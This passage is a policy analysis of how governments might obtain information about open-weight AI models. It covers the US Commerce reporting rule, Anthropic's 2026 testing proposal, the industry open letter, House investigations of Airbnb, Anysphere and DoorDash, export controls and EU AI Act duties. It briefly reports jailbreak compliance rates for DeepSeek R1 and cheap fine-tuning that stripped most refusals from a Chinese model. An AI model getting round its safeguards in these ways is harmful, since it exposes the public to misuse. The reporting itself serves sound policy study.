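The Bureau took comments until 11 October 2024 and asked in particular for advice on how often companies should report, how it should store what they sent, and where to set the thresholds.

The objection about burden is weak in this case. The Bureau estimated that the survey would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. For 15 companies, the top of its estimated range, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one employee. The Bureau described all the companies above the thresholds as well-resourced technology companies, and a company with nothing new to report could have said so. Even ten times that work would cost little compared with training a model of this size.

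A stronger objection is that the reports might not stay secret. The Bureau's files would have described how each leading developer protects its weights and which dangerous tasks its models do well, information that would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The Bureau replied that the Defense Production Act makes the answers confidential, but this restricts only what officials can disclose, and hackers could still steal the files. The Bureau acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and invited suggestions for storing it safely.

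Thresholds set at a fixed amount of computing power become less accurate every year. More companies cross them as chips improve, while developers learn to get the same abilities out of less computing. The Bureau promised to update the thresholds, but it would have had to raise and lower them often to cover dangerous models without also covering harmless ones.

Agencies normally respond to comments when they issue a final rule, but President Trump revoked the 2023 order before the Bureau had issued one. A further order, published in the Federal Register (2025) at the end of January 2025, directed officials to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked order, and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that impeded American dominance in AI. The new order doesn't mention the reporting rule by name. Naming it was hardly necessary, because a proposed rule isn't binding and this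 one had lost the instruction on which it was based. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so the government kept its underlying power to ask developers for information.

A different Commerce Department rule, issued in January 2025, put export controls on advanced chips and on the weights of some closed models. In May 2025 the department announced that it was rescinding that rule and told staff not to enforce it, according to the law firm Thompson Hine.

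Some of the ideas behind section 4.2 returned in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, though the Congressional Research Service notes that the order does not require licensing or preclearance. Because developers can refuse, the order doesn't satisfy people who think compliance has to be compulsory. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Senator Mark Warner of the Senate Intelligence Committee supported the order's provisions but criticised the administration for revoking an earlier order that did some of the same things.

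### What Anthropic asked for in 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models. Reports followed that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia organised an open letter defending open weights, which Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Anthropic as the most prominent holdout.

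On 27 July, Amodei (2026) replied in *Our position on open-weights models* that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and argues that banning American businesses from using open models would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to carry them out. But Anthropic also says open models may carry a higher risk than closed ones, because it is hard to monitor them or keep safeguards on them, and developers can't withdraw the weights.

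Amodei proposed three measures to address the dangers that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the US has, and that powerful models will help attackers or have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. He said the US should stop advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching China, including through smuggling. It should also crack down on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on huge numbers of answers from a stronger one. He also called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He wants to use the tests to determine whether open models are more dangerous. He added that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would need to agree to it.

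The statement gives few details about the testing, but a framework Anthropic (2026) published the month before gives many more. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the Bureau's, though the financial test would exempt most smaller developers. Covered developers would have to test for biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and, when they release a more capable model, a system card summarising tests and results. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted reports, examine the models and publish its own review.

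The framework also offers lawmakers several ways to stop a dangerous model. An agency could fine a developer, bar it from deploying more models until it corrects a violation, or, in extreme cases, make it restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse of these powers, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court, or allow it to act only on specified violations rather than on its own opinion of the risk.

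This framework improves on the Commerce rule by requiring companies to run tests and letting outsiders check the results. But it has no provisions specifically for open weights, and some of its parts don't suit them. The system card is due when the developer deploys the model, but once an open-weight model is released, the card is no longer useful for prevention. The developer must engage an evaluator regularly, though not necessarily before each release. An order to restrict a model already in use can't reach downloaded copies. And a company below the financial threshold could publish a dangerous model without reporting anything, even though the harm a model can do doesn't depend on its developer's revenue.

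The July statement corrects part of this by insisting on testing before release. It does not say how long before, or who would judge the results.

### Whether required testing would amount to a ban

Several critics think Anthropic is in effect asking for a ban. The software developer Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, calls mandatory safety testing "functionally a ban". Iaso complains that Anthropic never properly explained what the testing would involve, and reads the proposal as a plan for bureaucrats to review models before release. Iaso thinks this would confine progress to the laboratories of big companies.

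The complaint about vagueness is a fair criticism of the statement but a less fair one of the framework. Iaso's example also suggests that the effect would be narrower than that of a ban. Iaso runs a small version of Alibaba's Qwen at home to summarise messages and operate software tools. People have already downloaded that model, so a test before release would come too late to affect it. The statement is also favourable towards industry proposals to exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities.

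In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, published on the technology site Techdirt, Masnick (2026) objects mainly to the crackdown on distillation. He argues that if tests can catch dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, punishing distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. He overlooks Amodei's stated reason, which is to stop China's government from catching up with the United States, something a safety test wouldn't do. Masnick is right, though, that the measure would make good open-weight models harder to build, whatever its purpose. He accepts that safety testing is important but warns that once the law requires it, it can turn into box-checking that only the largest companies can afford.

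David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, makes a related charge of regulatory capture, in which a company uses regulation to keep out rivals. He calls the proposed agency "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicts that models would wait in long queues while China carried on without them. Kahn reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, through exemptions based on revenue, spending or a model's abilities. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. That is a reasonable reply to the claim that regulation always destroys competition, but restaurants don't need approval for each new recipe. The risk of queues depends on how many models need testing and how many qualified testers there are, and Anthropic concedes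 in its framework that there is not yet a mature system of independent evaluators.

A stronger argument for the critics' conclusion than any of these is that the same rule can affect open and closed models differently, even when they are equally capable. A closed model and an open one might be equally good at helping someone make a biological weapon. The closed model's developer can filter out dangerous requests and cut off suspicious customers, but anyone can remove the open model's safeguards. Anthropic's framework would let the agency act if a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account", so the closed model could pass this test while the open one failed. The open model's developer could do little to pass except remove the dangerous knowledge or keep the weights private.

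Mandatory testing with a power to block releases would probably work as a ban on open release for models above some level of danger. Less dangerous models would face some delay and paperwork. Amodei hopes that new training methods will make more open models safe enough to pass, and cites research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable modules. Until such methods work reliably, whether the critics are right depends on how much risk the government accepts, and Anthropic has not proposed a figure.

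## The view that open release should be left free or encouraged

Supporters of open weights worry that a testing rule could turn into a ban, because they think a government that collects reports about risk will be pressed to restrict releases. In their view, a lot would be lost if it did, since open weights make AI cheaper and more competitive, let outsiders check models, and help people defend computers against attack. Some would therefore keep official questions to a minimum, and others also want the government to pay for or promote open models.

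### The July 2026 letter

The main statement of this view is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter that followed the release of Kimi K3. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 signatories on 24 July, the first day, and more than 270 had signed by 3 August. They include chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD, security companies such as CrowdStrike, and non-profits such as Mozilla and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its own models. Other signatories include Google and OpenAI, which sell access to closed models, and DoorDash, one of the companies House committees were investigating for using Chinese models.

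Many of the signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. As AI News points out, Nvidia, IBM and Dell sell more equipment and services when customers have more models to run, whoever built them. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence for the policy, though the signatories' arguments may still be right.

The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* cites Lindy, an AI assistant start-up that replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with a cheaper open model. That model came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so cheap access doesn't by itself produce the American leadership in the letter's title. The signatories also expect more competition among developers, cloud companies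 and chipmakers, and more control for customers over their own data.

Supporters of open release argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need similarly capable models to find and repair security flaws. They add that many people can examine an open model, while a closed one can still be breached or misused, and can fail in ways outsiders never notice.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of published weights and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they argue that prohibition is the wrong response. The letter doesn't discuss other measures a government could take, such as requiring a test, a report, or notice before a release. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to counter any government instinct to ban or limit open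 models over safety, which Willison finds reasonable after what happened to Anthropic's Fable 5. That would explain why the signatories concentrate on prohibition.

They ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also want officials to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying of closed models, and to deal with the copying through targeted laws and contracts.

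None of this rules out asking developers questions. The signatories favour rigorous evaluation and red-teaming, along with protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Tying protections to demonstrated harms is hard to reconcile with their admission that developers lose control of published weights.

### Policies that favour open models

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade body whose members include Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, argued again for access to open-weight models on 2 December 2026. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that BSA argued the benefits, including lower AI costs, reach companies across industries. BSA had made a fuller case in August in *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026). It wanted federal agencies to judge products on performance, security and fitness for purpose, without ruling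 out those built on open models. It also asked for official guidance on checking where an open model came from and whether anyone had tampered with it.

Its most important principle is "Tie responsibility to conduct, not release". A bank that let an unreliable model refuse loans would be responsible for the refusals, however it had obtained the model. This is sensible for banks but much less effective against a criminal who runs a model on a private computer, because the authorities may not learn of the conduct until the damage is done. The proposed guidance would also require facts about a model's origins that often only the developer has, so BSA's programme depends on some disclosure.

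The Trump administration adopted much of this outlook in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan left the choice between open and closed release to developers but committed the government to creating a supportive environment for open models. Its practical reasons were that start-ups would not have to depend on a closed provider, organisations could keep sensitive data to themselves, and academics need the weights for rigorous experiments. The administration also had a geopolitical reason, since open models might become global standards and it wanted those standards to be American.

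Its proposals included better access to computing power for start-ups and academics. NTIA, which a year earlier had been studying whether open weights were dangerous, was now to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them. Officials were still to evaluate leading models for national-security risks in partnership with developers. The plan also used a request for information to support deregulation, by having officials ask businesses and the public which federal rules were holding AI back.

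The government's support has since been uneven. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, found no mention of open weights or open-source software in the White House's national-security technology strategy of August 2026, although the White House says the strategy's lists are not comprehensive. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that Congress advanced a bill in September to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The House Homeland Security Committee also recommended building an American alternative.

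Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers that deliver open models meeting set standards of performance and safety. Developers would have to show that their models were safe to collect the money, so officials would learn about the models without compelling anyone to provide information. This approach would give officials no information from foreign developers or from American developers that didn't want the money.

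### Whether the marginal risk is low

Supporters often fail to separate three claims: that open weights add little risk, that restrictions would fail, and that even asking for information does harm. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others, and they have very different implications for information requests.

The claim about risk had good support in 2024, when NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions. GitHub's *Helping policymakers weigh the benefits of open source AI* shares that conclusion. But NTIA called the balance of risks and benefits too difficult to judge, which is different from finding that the risk was low. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* quotes the passage.

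The evidence on hacking has become more worrying. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If software companies can use those months to fix the flaws that a closed model finds, the open release that follows may add little risk, but it may add a great deal if they can't.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. Even if so, a particular release can still be dangerous. It is reasonable to presume that a small model that runs on a laptop and trails the leading models by a year or more poses a low marginal risk, but the same claim about the most capable open models needs evidence.

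Much of that evidence comes from developers' own tests, so the claim that risk is low is hardly a reason not to ask for the results. A developer whose model really adds little risk should also find its report easy to write. But the claim does reduce what a government can expect to gain from asking. If officials already know that a whole class of models is harmless, they have no good reason to demand reports on those models.

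### Whether restrictions would fail

Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. If the United States forbade its companies to publish weights, attackers could still download these models. Brookings warns that American rules penalising open models would give other countries the lead in them, and Hedlin adds that the models spreading abroad might then be more dangerous.

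The argument that restrictions are futile is strong while American open models are behind, because a ban on publishing the second-best model keeps little from an attacker who can get the best one. The argument would weaken if Hedlin's subsidies worked. An American company might then be the first to publish a model with some dangerous ability, and a restriction could delay the spread of that ability until a foreign developer caught up.

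It is also a weak argument against requesting information, because a government that can't prevent a dangerous model from spreading has all the more need for early warning, so that hospitals and software companies can prepare. Limited reach is still a problem, though, because reports from American developers alone would leave out most of the leading open models.

### Whether the questions themselves do harm

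Only the claim that asking questions does harm counts against information requests themselves. The Abundance Institute (2024), a non-profit that promotes new technologies, made a version of this claim to NTIA. It saw the consultation's questions as a step towards sorting models into categories and placing burdens on their developers, and wanted NTIA to presume that the benefits of openness outweigh the drawbacks. In support, it cited a study that found open-source components in 96 per cent of 1,607 software codebases. The figure shows how useful open-source software is, but it is less informative about model weights, because nobody can read them line by line as a programmer reads code.

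In a July letter to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee about AI legislation in general, BSA (2026) accepted that regulators might request documents when they suspect a violation. But it opposed any "routine, proactive reporting obligation", arguing that it would burden companies, sweep too broadly and make leaks of sensitive information more likely, while doing little for transparency. These objections apply to compulsory reports, not to voluntary public consultations. Waiting for a suspected violation also suits open weights poorly, because if publishing a dangerous model breaks no law, officials would have no grounds to request documents about it before release.

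A questionnaire of fixed length burdens small developers more than large ones. The Commerce Department's proposed rule might have taken 333 hours a year, which would be between 3 and 4 per cent of the working time of a non-profit with five researchers. Volunteers might decide not to publish.

A threshold can remove most of this burden. No five-person group could have paid for a training run of 10^26 operations, and someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model uses far too little computing power to qualify. European law likewise exempts open-source models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk. BSA itself accepts narrow rules for the most advanced models if lawmakers combine a high computing threshold with an evaluation of what the model can do. Someone must run that evaluation to determine whether a model is covered, so even under BSA's scheme a developer near the threshold would have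 to answer at least one question.

The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, argued that New York's proposed RAISE Act would harm start-ups and effectively block the release of frontier open-source models there. It gave no cost figures, and the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. The AI Alliance made a better point when it warned that developers would be liable for uses they can't control. This is a serious problem for developers of open-weight models, who can't cut off a dangerous user. But lawmakers can require developers to report on a model without making them liable for everything that people later do with it.

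Information requests would still have some chilling effect under a well-chosen threshold, because a developer may not know whether next year's model will be covered or whether officials will lower the limit. Questions written for closed models also make open ones look bad. A developer asked how it monitors its users can only reply that it doesn't, which sounds negligent even though the same is true of every downloadable model.

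The remaining fear is that reports will lead to restrictions. This is plausible because an official who reads an alarming report and does nothing will be blamed if someone later uses the model in an attack, while hardly anyone will blame the official for a useful model that never came out. The record so far doesn't support this fear. NTIA's consultation ended with advice against immediate restrictions, which BSA and the AI Alliance welcomed. The Commerce Department's compulsory survey of January 2024 led to no known restriction on open weights.

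The department did act against Anthropic in June 2026, but after a warning from Amazon rather than a routine report. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators complained that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" gave customers more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models. In October, Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, despite two months of speculation, the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. These are only a few cases, and a permanent reporting scheme might create more pressure than a single survey did. Still, the Anthropic case shows that officials can impose sudden restrictions without such a scheme, and regular information might make their decisions less erratic.

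Supporters of open weights also have their own reason to want disclosure, because the scrutiny they praise depends on it. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, so only well-equipped groups can run and test the full model. Even those groups can't learn from the weights which tests the developer ran or which ones the model failed. The Open Technology Institute (2024), which wants open models to flourish, told NTIA that the government should require "meaningful transparency and accountability" from all foundation models, open or closed. If developers published their test results, outside researchers could spend less time repeating the tests and more time looking for what the developers had missed.

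## The view that hosts, deployers and exporters matter more than developers

Disclosure rules have little effect on developers that don't have to answer, and many of the best open-weight models come from China. In the latest independent ranking that the two House committees reviewed, the top American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). In *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong found that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights, and that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. American officials may have no way of making Alibaba answer a request for information.

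Even a helpful developer would know little about what happened to its model after release. A deployer knows which product contains the model, what data it handles and how hard it would be to replace. A host knows which customers it runs the model for, and a chip exporter knows who bought the hardware. The deployer can also switch to another model, the host can refuse to serve the original, and the exporter can turn down a sale. The developer's safeguards, meanwhile, may not last. Bot Mutiny reports that an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent.

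People who hold this view would therefore question the companies that host, deploy or export a model, and restrict them if necessary. The main example is the investigation that two House committees ran from April to November 2026.

### Why the investigation began

The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), together with the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere on 29 April. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said publicly that the company relied on Qwen because it was "fast and cheap".

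Anysphere had been less open about its base model. According to the committees' letter to the company, it released Composer 2, a model for its Cursor coding tool, on 19 March and said it had built the model by further training a base model, which it didn't name. Within hours, an independent developer inspecting Cursor's API traffic found an internal label pointing to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Anysphere confirmed only afterwards that it had used Kimi, and a co-founder called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base".

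The committees also complained more broadly about distillation. In February, American laboratories had told Congress that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with American models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Six days before the letters went out, the White House's science and technology office described such campaigns as deliberate and industrial in scale.

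The two chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in mind. A House committee warned about its equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it and similar equipment. In their final report, the House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner argue that AI models will be harder to remove because people can rename them and build them into other products.

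The April letter to Airbnb made a weaker case about the immediate dangers. It warned that Chinese models censor their answers, have poor safeguards and may send data to China. But the data warning applied to models used through an API, and Airbnb turned out to be running Qwen on servers in the United States. The safety figures came from tests of DeepSeek's R1, which complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious prompts when testers used common jailbreaks, against 8 per cent for comparable American models. The letter argued that Qwen must have the same weaknesses because it is subject to the same Chinese content rules. That doesn't follow, because two developers can obey the same rules and still differ widely in how well they train their models to refuse dangerous requests.

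### What the committees asked for

The committees added DoorDash in July, after its co-founder Andy Fang posted that the company was using Kimi K2.6 for the easier parts of an internal code-review system. Each company had two weeks to produce its documents and about a week after that to brief the committees' staff.

| Company | What had already become public | Some of the things the committees requested |
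|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Its chief executive's remark about Qwen | Security evaluations of the weights; internal comparisons with non-Chinese models; the monthly volume of customer data each model processed |
| Anysphere | The Kimi model underneath Composer 2 | Internal messages about whether and when to tell customers; contracts with the firms that host its models |
| DoorDash | Its co-founder's post about Kimi K2.6 | An inventory of all Chinese models evaluated or used since January 2025; security tests; plans for replacing a model |

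The letter to DoorDash was the best designed. For each model, it asked for the exact version, any modifications, where DoorDash had obtained the files and where it ran them. It also asked, where applicable, for a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file is altered. If researchers later found a fault in one version of Kimi, officials could use the answers to check whether DoorDash was running that version.

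The letter also listed types of security tests and asked DoorDash to explain why it had skipped any of them. The company had to say whether the test was irrelevant, or whether it had relied on someone else's test, accepted the risk, or dealt with the risk in another way. This avoids a weakness of the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule, which would have let a developer that had run no tests say only that it had no results.

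The committees seem to have learned from the first two companies. By July they accepted that choosing the infrastructure a model runs on may reduce some risks to data. They also wrote that evidence of distillation would not by itself show that a model contained malicious code. These are important corrections to the April letters, and the committees would probably not have made them if they had written only to Chinese developers.

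### What the companies revealed

All three companies supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb said that one customised version of Qwen powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises roughly 250,000 customer-support cases and calls a day.

DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or tested models from six or more Chinese developers. The company was using 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. DoorDash could need up to six months to replace one that was embedded in a larger system, but it could move most of its other uses almost immediately.

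The DoorDash answers are the best evidence that questioning deployers works. Fang's post had mentioned one Chinese model, but the committees learned of 25 model families. Moonshot and Alibaba could not have supplied this information, because DoorDash and Airbnb had not paid the Chinese developers or signed agreements with them. A government that might restrict a model could also use the six-month estimate to judge how much notice companies would need.

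The committees learned less about the origin of Composer 2. According to Bot Mutiny, their report relied on Anysphere's technical report and press coverage for the origin, which an outsider had discovered before the inquiry began.

The companies' answers also don't show how common the practice is. The committees called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive" and had chosen companies whose use of Chinese models was already public. They found that use across the economy is hard to track because a company can download the weights without a contract or a payment, so its spending records may reveal little.

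The available statistics are poor measures of how much models are used. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading repository, but one download might serve millions of customers or none. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the three most heavily used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in October were Chinese. That ranking omits use by companies like Airbnb if they run their models elsewhere.

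Choosing companies this way also gives others a reason to keep quiet. DoorDash received its letter 25 days after its co-founder's post, while a competitor that used the same model and said nothing might not have received one. If Congress continues to investigate mainly the companies that talk about their models, companies will probably say less about them. A duty that applied to every company above a certain size would remove this incentive.

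### "Know What Is Running"

Some of the 12 recommendations in the committees' report are under the heading "Know What Is Running". The proposals that best fit this heading are a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. If Cursor had come with such a list in March, a customer could have seen that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5 before deciding whether to let it read confidential code.

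The committees also want to keep Chinese-developed models out of federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver process, and out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. A contractor can't comply with such a rule unless it knows which models its suppliers use, so the government would need something like the bill of materials first. It would also need to ask its own agencies which models they use. Reuters found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

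In November, the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a simpler measure that would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters' sources said the aim was to discourage companies from using them without imposing new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Moolenaar welcomed the idea, but it wasn't clear whether it had much support within the administration.

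With a public notice, the government would learn about companies it hadn't thought to question. But the notice would contain much less information than DoorDash's answers, and it might mislead. Airbnb says that its AI work runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it uses a few Chinese ones only through approved American providers. Thomson Reuters says it has "substantially retrained" the Qwen model it uses. A one-line notice would not distinguish either company from one that sends its customers' data to a server in China.

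Chinese experts quoted by the state newspaper Global Times called the DoorDash request politically driven and warned that such actions would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Costs could plausibly rise if companies give up cheap models out of embarrassment, but embarrassment may not be enough to make them do so. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, interviewed for *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), expects companies to keep ignoring security for the sake of a lower initial cost.

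### Where export controls can work

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a place where somebody can still stop something from passing.

Khawam begins with the June export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls required a licence for any foreign user, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify nationalities in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. American export rules generally exempt published software, so similar controls on open weights would have to apply before release.

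Hardware is the other obvious chokepoint, because training a leading model takes many advanced chips and American companies design most of the best ones. But export controls on those chips help only if they work. In July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said Moonshot had trained models on advanced Nvidia GB300 systems that it wasn't authorised to obtain. If he is right, the sellers, resellers and data-centre operators who handled those systems are the people worth questioning, since Moonshot has little reason to explain how it got them.

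Restricting chips is a weaker way to control a model once its weights are public, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that Alibaba said its own chips could run Kimi K3, and that a platform using Huawei chips had also adapted to the model by the day after its weights came out. Tighter American chip controls would do little to stop people in China from using Kimi K3, though they might delay its successor.

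Putting a developer on the Entity List has similar limits, because a listed firm can still publish its weights. Zhou found no new listings over distillation by October, but Zhipu was already on the list when it released what the National Institute of Standards and Technology called the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. The listing may still have slowed Zhipu down.

China's government is best placed to stop a Chinese company from releasing a model's weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes that Beijing can certainly prevent such releases, through the law or otherwise. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) see Beijing moving towards a system in which companies release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones in China.

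American officials might therefore achieve more by negotiating with Beijing than by writing to Moonshot. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, but they treat this as a commercial risk for companies that depend on those models. Someone worried mainly about cyberattacks would welcome such a restriction.

### The proposed ban on Chinese models

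Speculation about a ban grew in July 2026, before anyone could download Kimi K3. On 22 July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable to develop it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same month that the administration could sanction Chinese companies that stole American technology through distillation. Start-up founders urged President Trump not to cut off Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, while officials were still considering what to do.

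Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed the concerns and said excellent open-source models should be used. The Center for a New American Security (2026) disagreed with both Huang and the supporters of a ban. It noted that the industry's open letter on open weights never mentions China, and argued that the United States should gather better evidence about the risks and act directly to weaken China's developers. Better evidence would help with any of these policies, while a ban would commit the government to one policy before it knew who was using the models.

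In November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asked what a ban would actually look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. Whether a ban is feasible depends mostly on what it forbids:

- **Use in federal work.** The government could write this into its contracts and punish contractors that lied.
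- **Hosting by American companies.** Large hosts are easy to find and would probably comply, but people could still get the files from hosts elsewhere.
- **Use by any American business.** Large companies would mostly obey if they knew what they were running. Officials would struggle to detect the others.
- **Downloading or possessing the weights.** Officials could enforce this only by searching private computers, and copies would remain available abroad.

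All of these versions need a definition of a Chinese model. Composer 2 is an American product with a Chinese base, and Thomson Reuters has retrained its copy of Qwen. A ban on every derivative might cover thousands of American-made models, but if modified models were exempt, companies could avoid the ban with a little fine-tuning.

A ban on hosting could also damage American influence. Many foreign developers store and find models through American companies such as Hugging Face. If the US government ordered these companies to remove popular models, other governments would have a good reason to build their own repositories, and American officials would then have fewer hosts to question.

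### What deployers and hosts cannot tell

A deployer can only report what it knows. Townsend (2026), in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?*, describes Cisco research showing that a country-of-origin label can hide the earlier models that a model depends on, and any behaviour or security risks it may have inherited from them. The House committees say that more than 50,000 businesses use Cursor. On the morning of Composer 2's release, any of them could have truthfully told an investigator that it knew of no Chinese model in the product.

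Ordinary users know even less about a model's origin. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, warns that Europeans could encounter Chinese government narratives through chatbots without knowing that the underlying model was Chinese. In the agency's tests, developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove this influence. A bill of materials would help only if each company in the chain honestly reported what it had received from the one before. Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could rename the model and leave it off the list.

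Hosts usually know which models they serve, but their customers can switch to another host. If Airbnb's American provider dropped Qwen, Airbnb could look for another provider or run the weights itself. Replacing a host is harder for the largest models, because few organisations have the hardware to run something the size of Kimi K3. Questions to hosts are therefore likely to be most informative about the most capable models, at least until developers produce smaller versions that perform nearly as well.

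Neither kind of request reaches copies that people run privately. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls the adoption of open models inherently hard to measure. The committees found a Chinese military project that required four Chinese companies' models to work on a network isolated from the internet. No outside host would see that use, and a criminal group with enough hardware could run models the same way.

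The investigation was mostly about dangers to the people who use Chinese models, such as insecure code, censorship and dependence. Airbnb and DoorDash could answer questions about those dangers, and can reduce them by changing models. Neither company is likely to use a model to attack others. In July the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) reported that extremists were increasingly turning to models without safeguards. Letters to companies like Airbnb and DoorDash won't reveal which models extremists have downloaded.

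## Whether the law can make a developer answer

Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash gave the House committees documents without waiting for a subpoena. A developer may be less willing, because an honest answer could stop it from publishing its model. Whether the law can make it answer depends on whether the law covers it, what officials may ask, and what happens if it refuses. The European Union has the strongest powers. American states mostly require developers to publish documents rather than answer questions, and the federal government has relied on a Korean War statute written with the defence industry in mind.

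### What the EU requires of open models

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops the model and first supplies it in Europe under its own name. These duties apply wherever the company is based. The Act also covers models supplied for free in the course of business, so a company that uploads weights to a public repository is still a provider.

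Since 2 August 2025, the provider of a new general-purpose model has had to:

1. Keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give this on request to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement unit.
2. Inform companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits.
3. Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the training data.

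Older models, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027.

Providers of open-source models need only do the last two. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences with restrictions based on the number of users. Meta's Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so publishing the weights isn't enough to qualify for the exemption.

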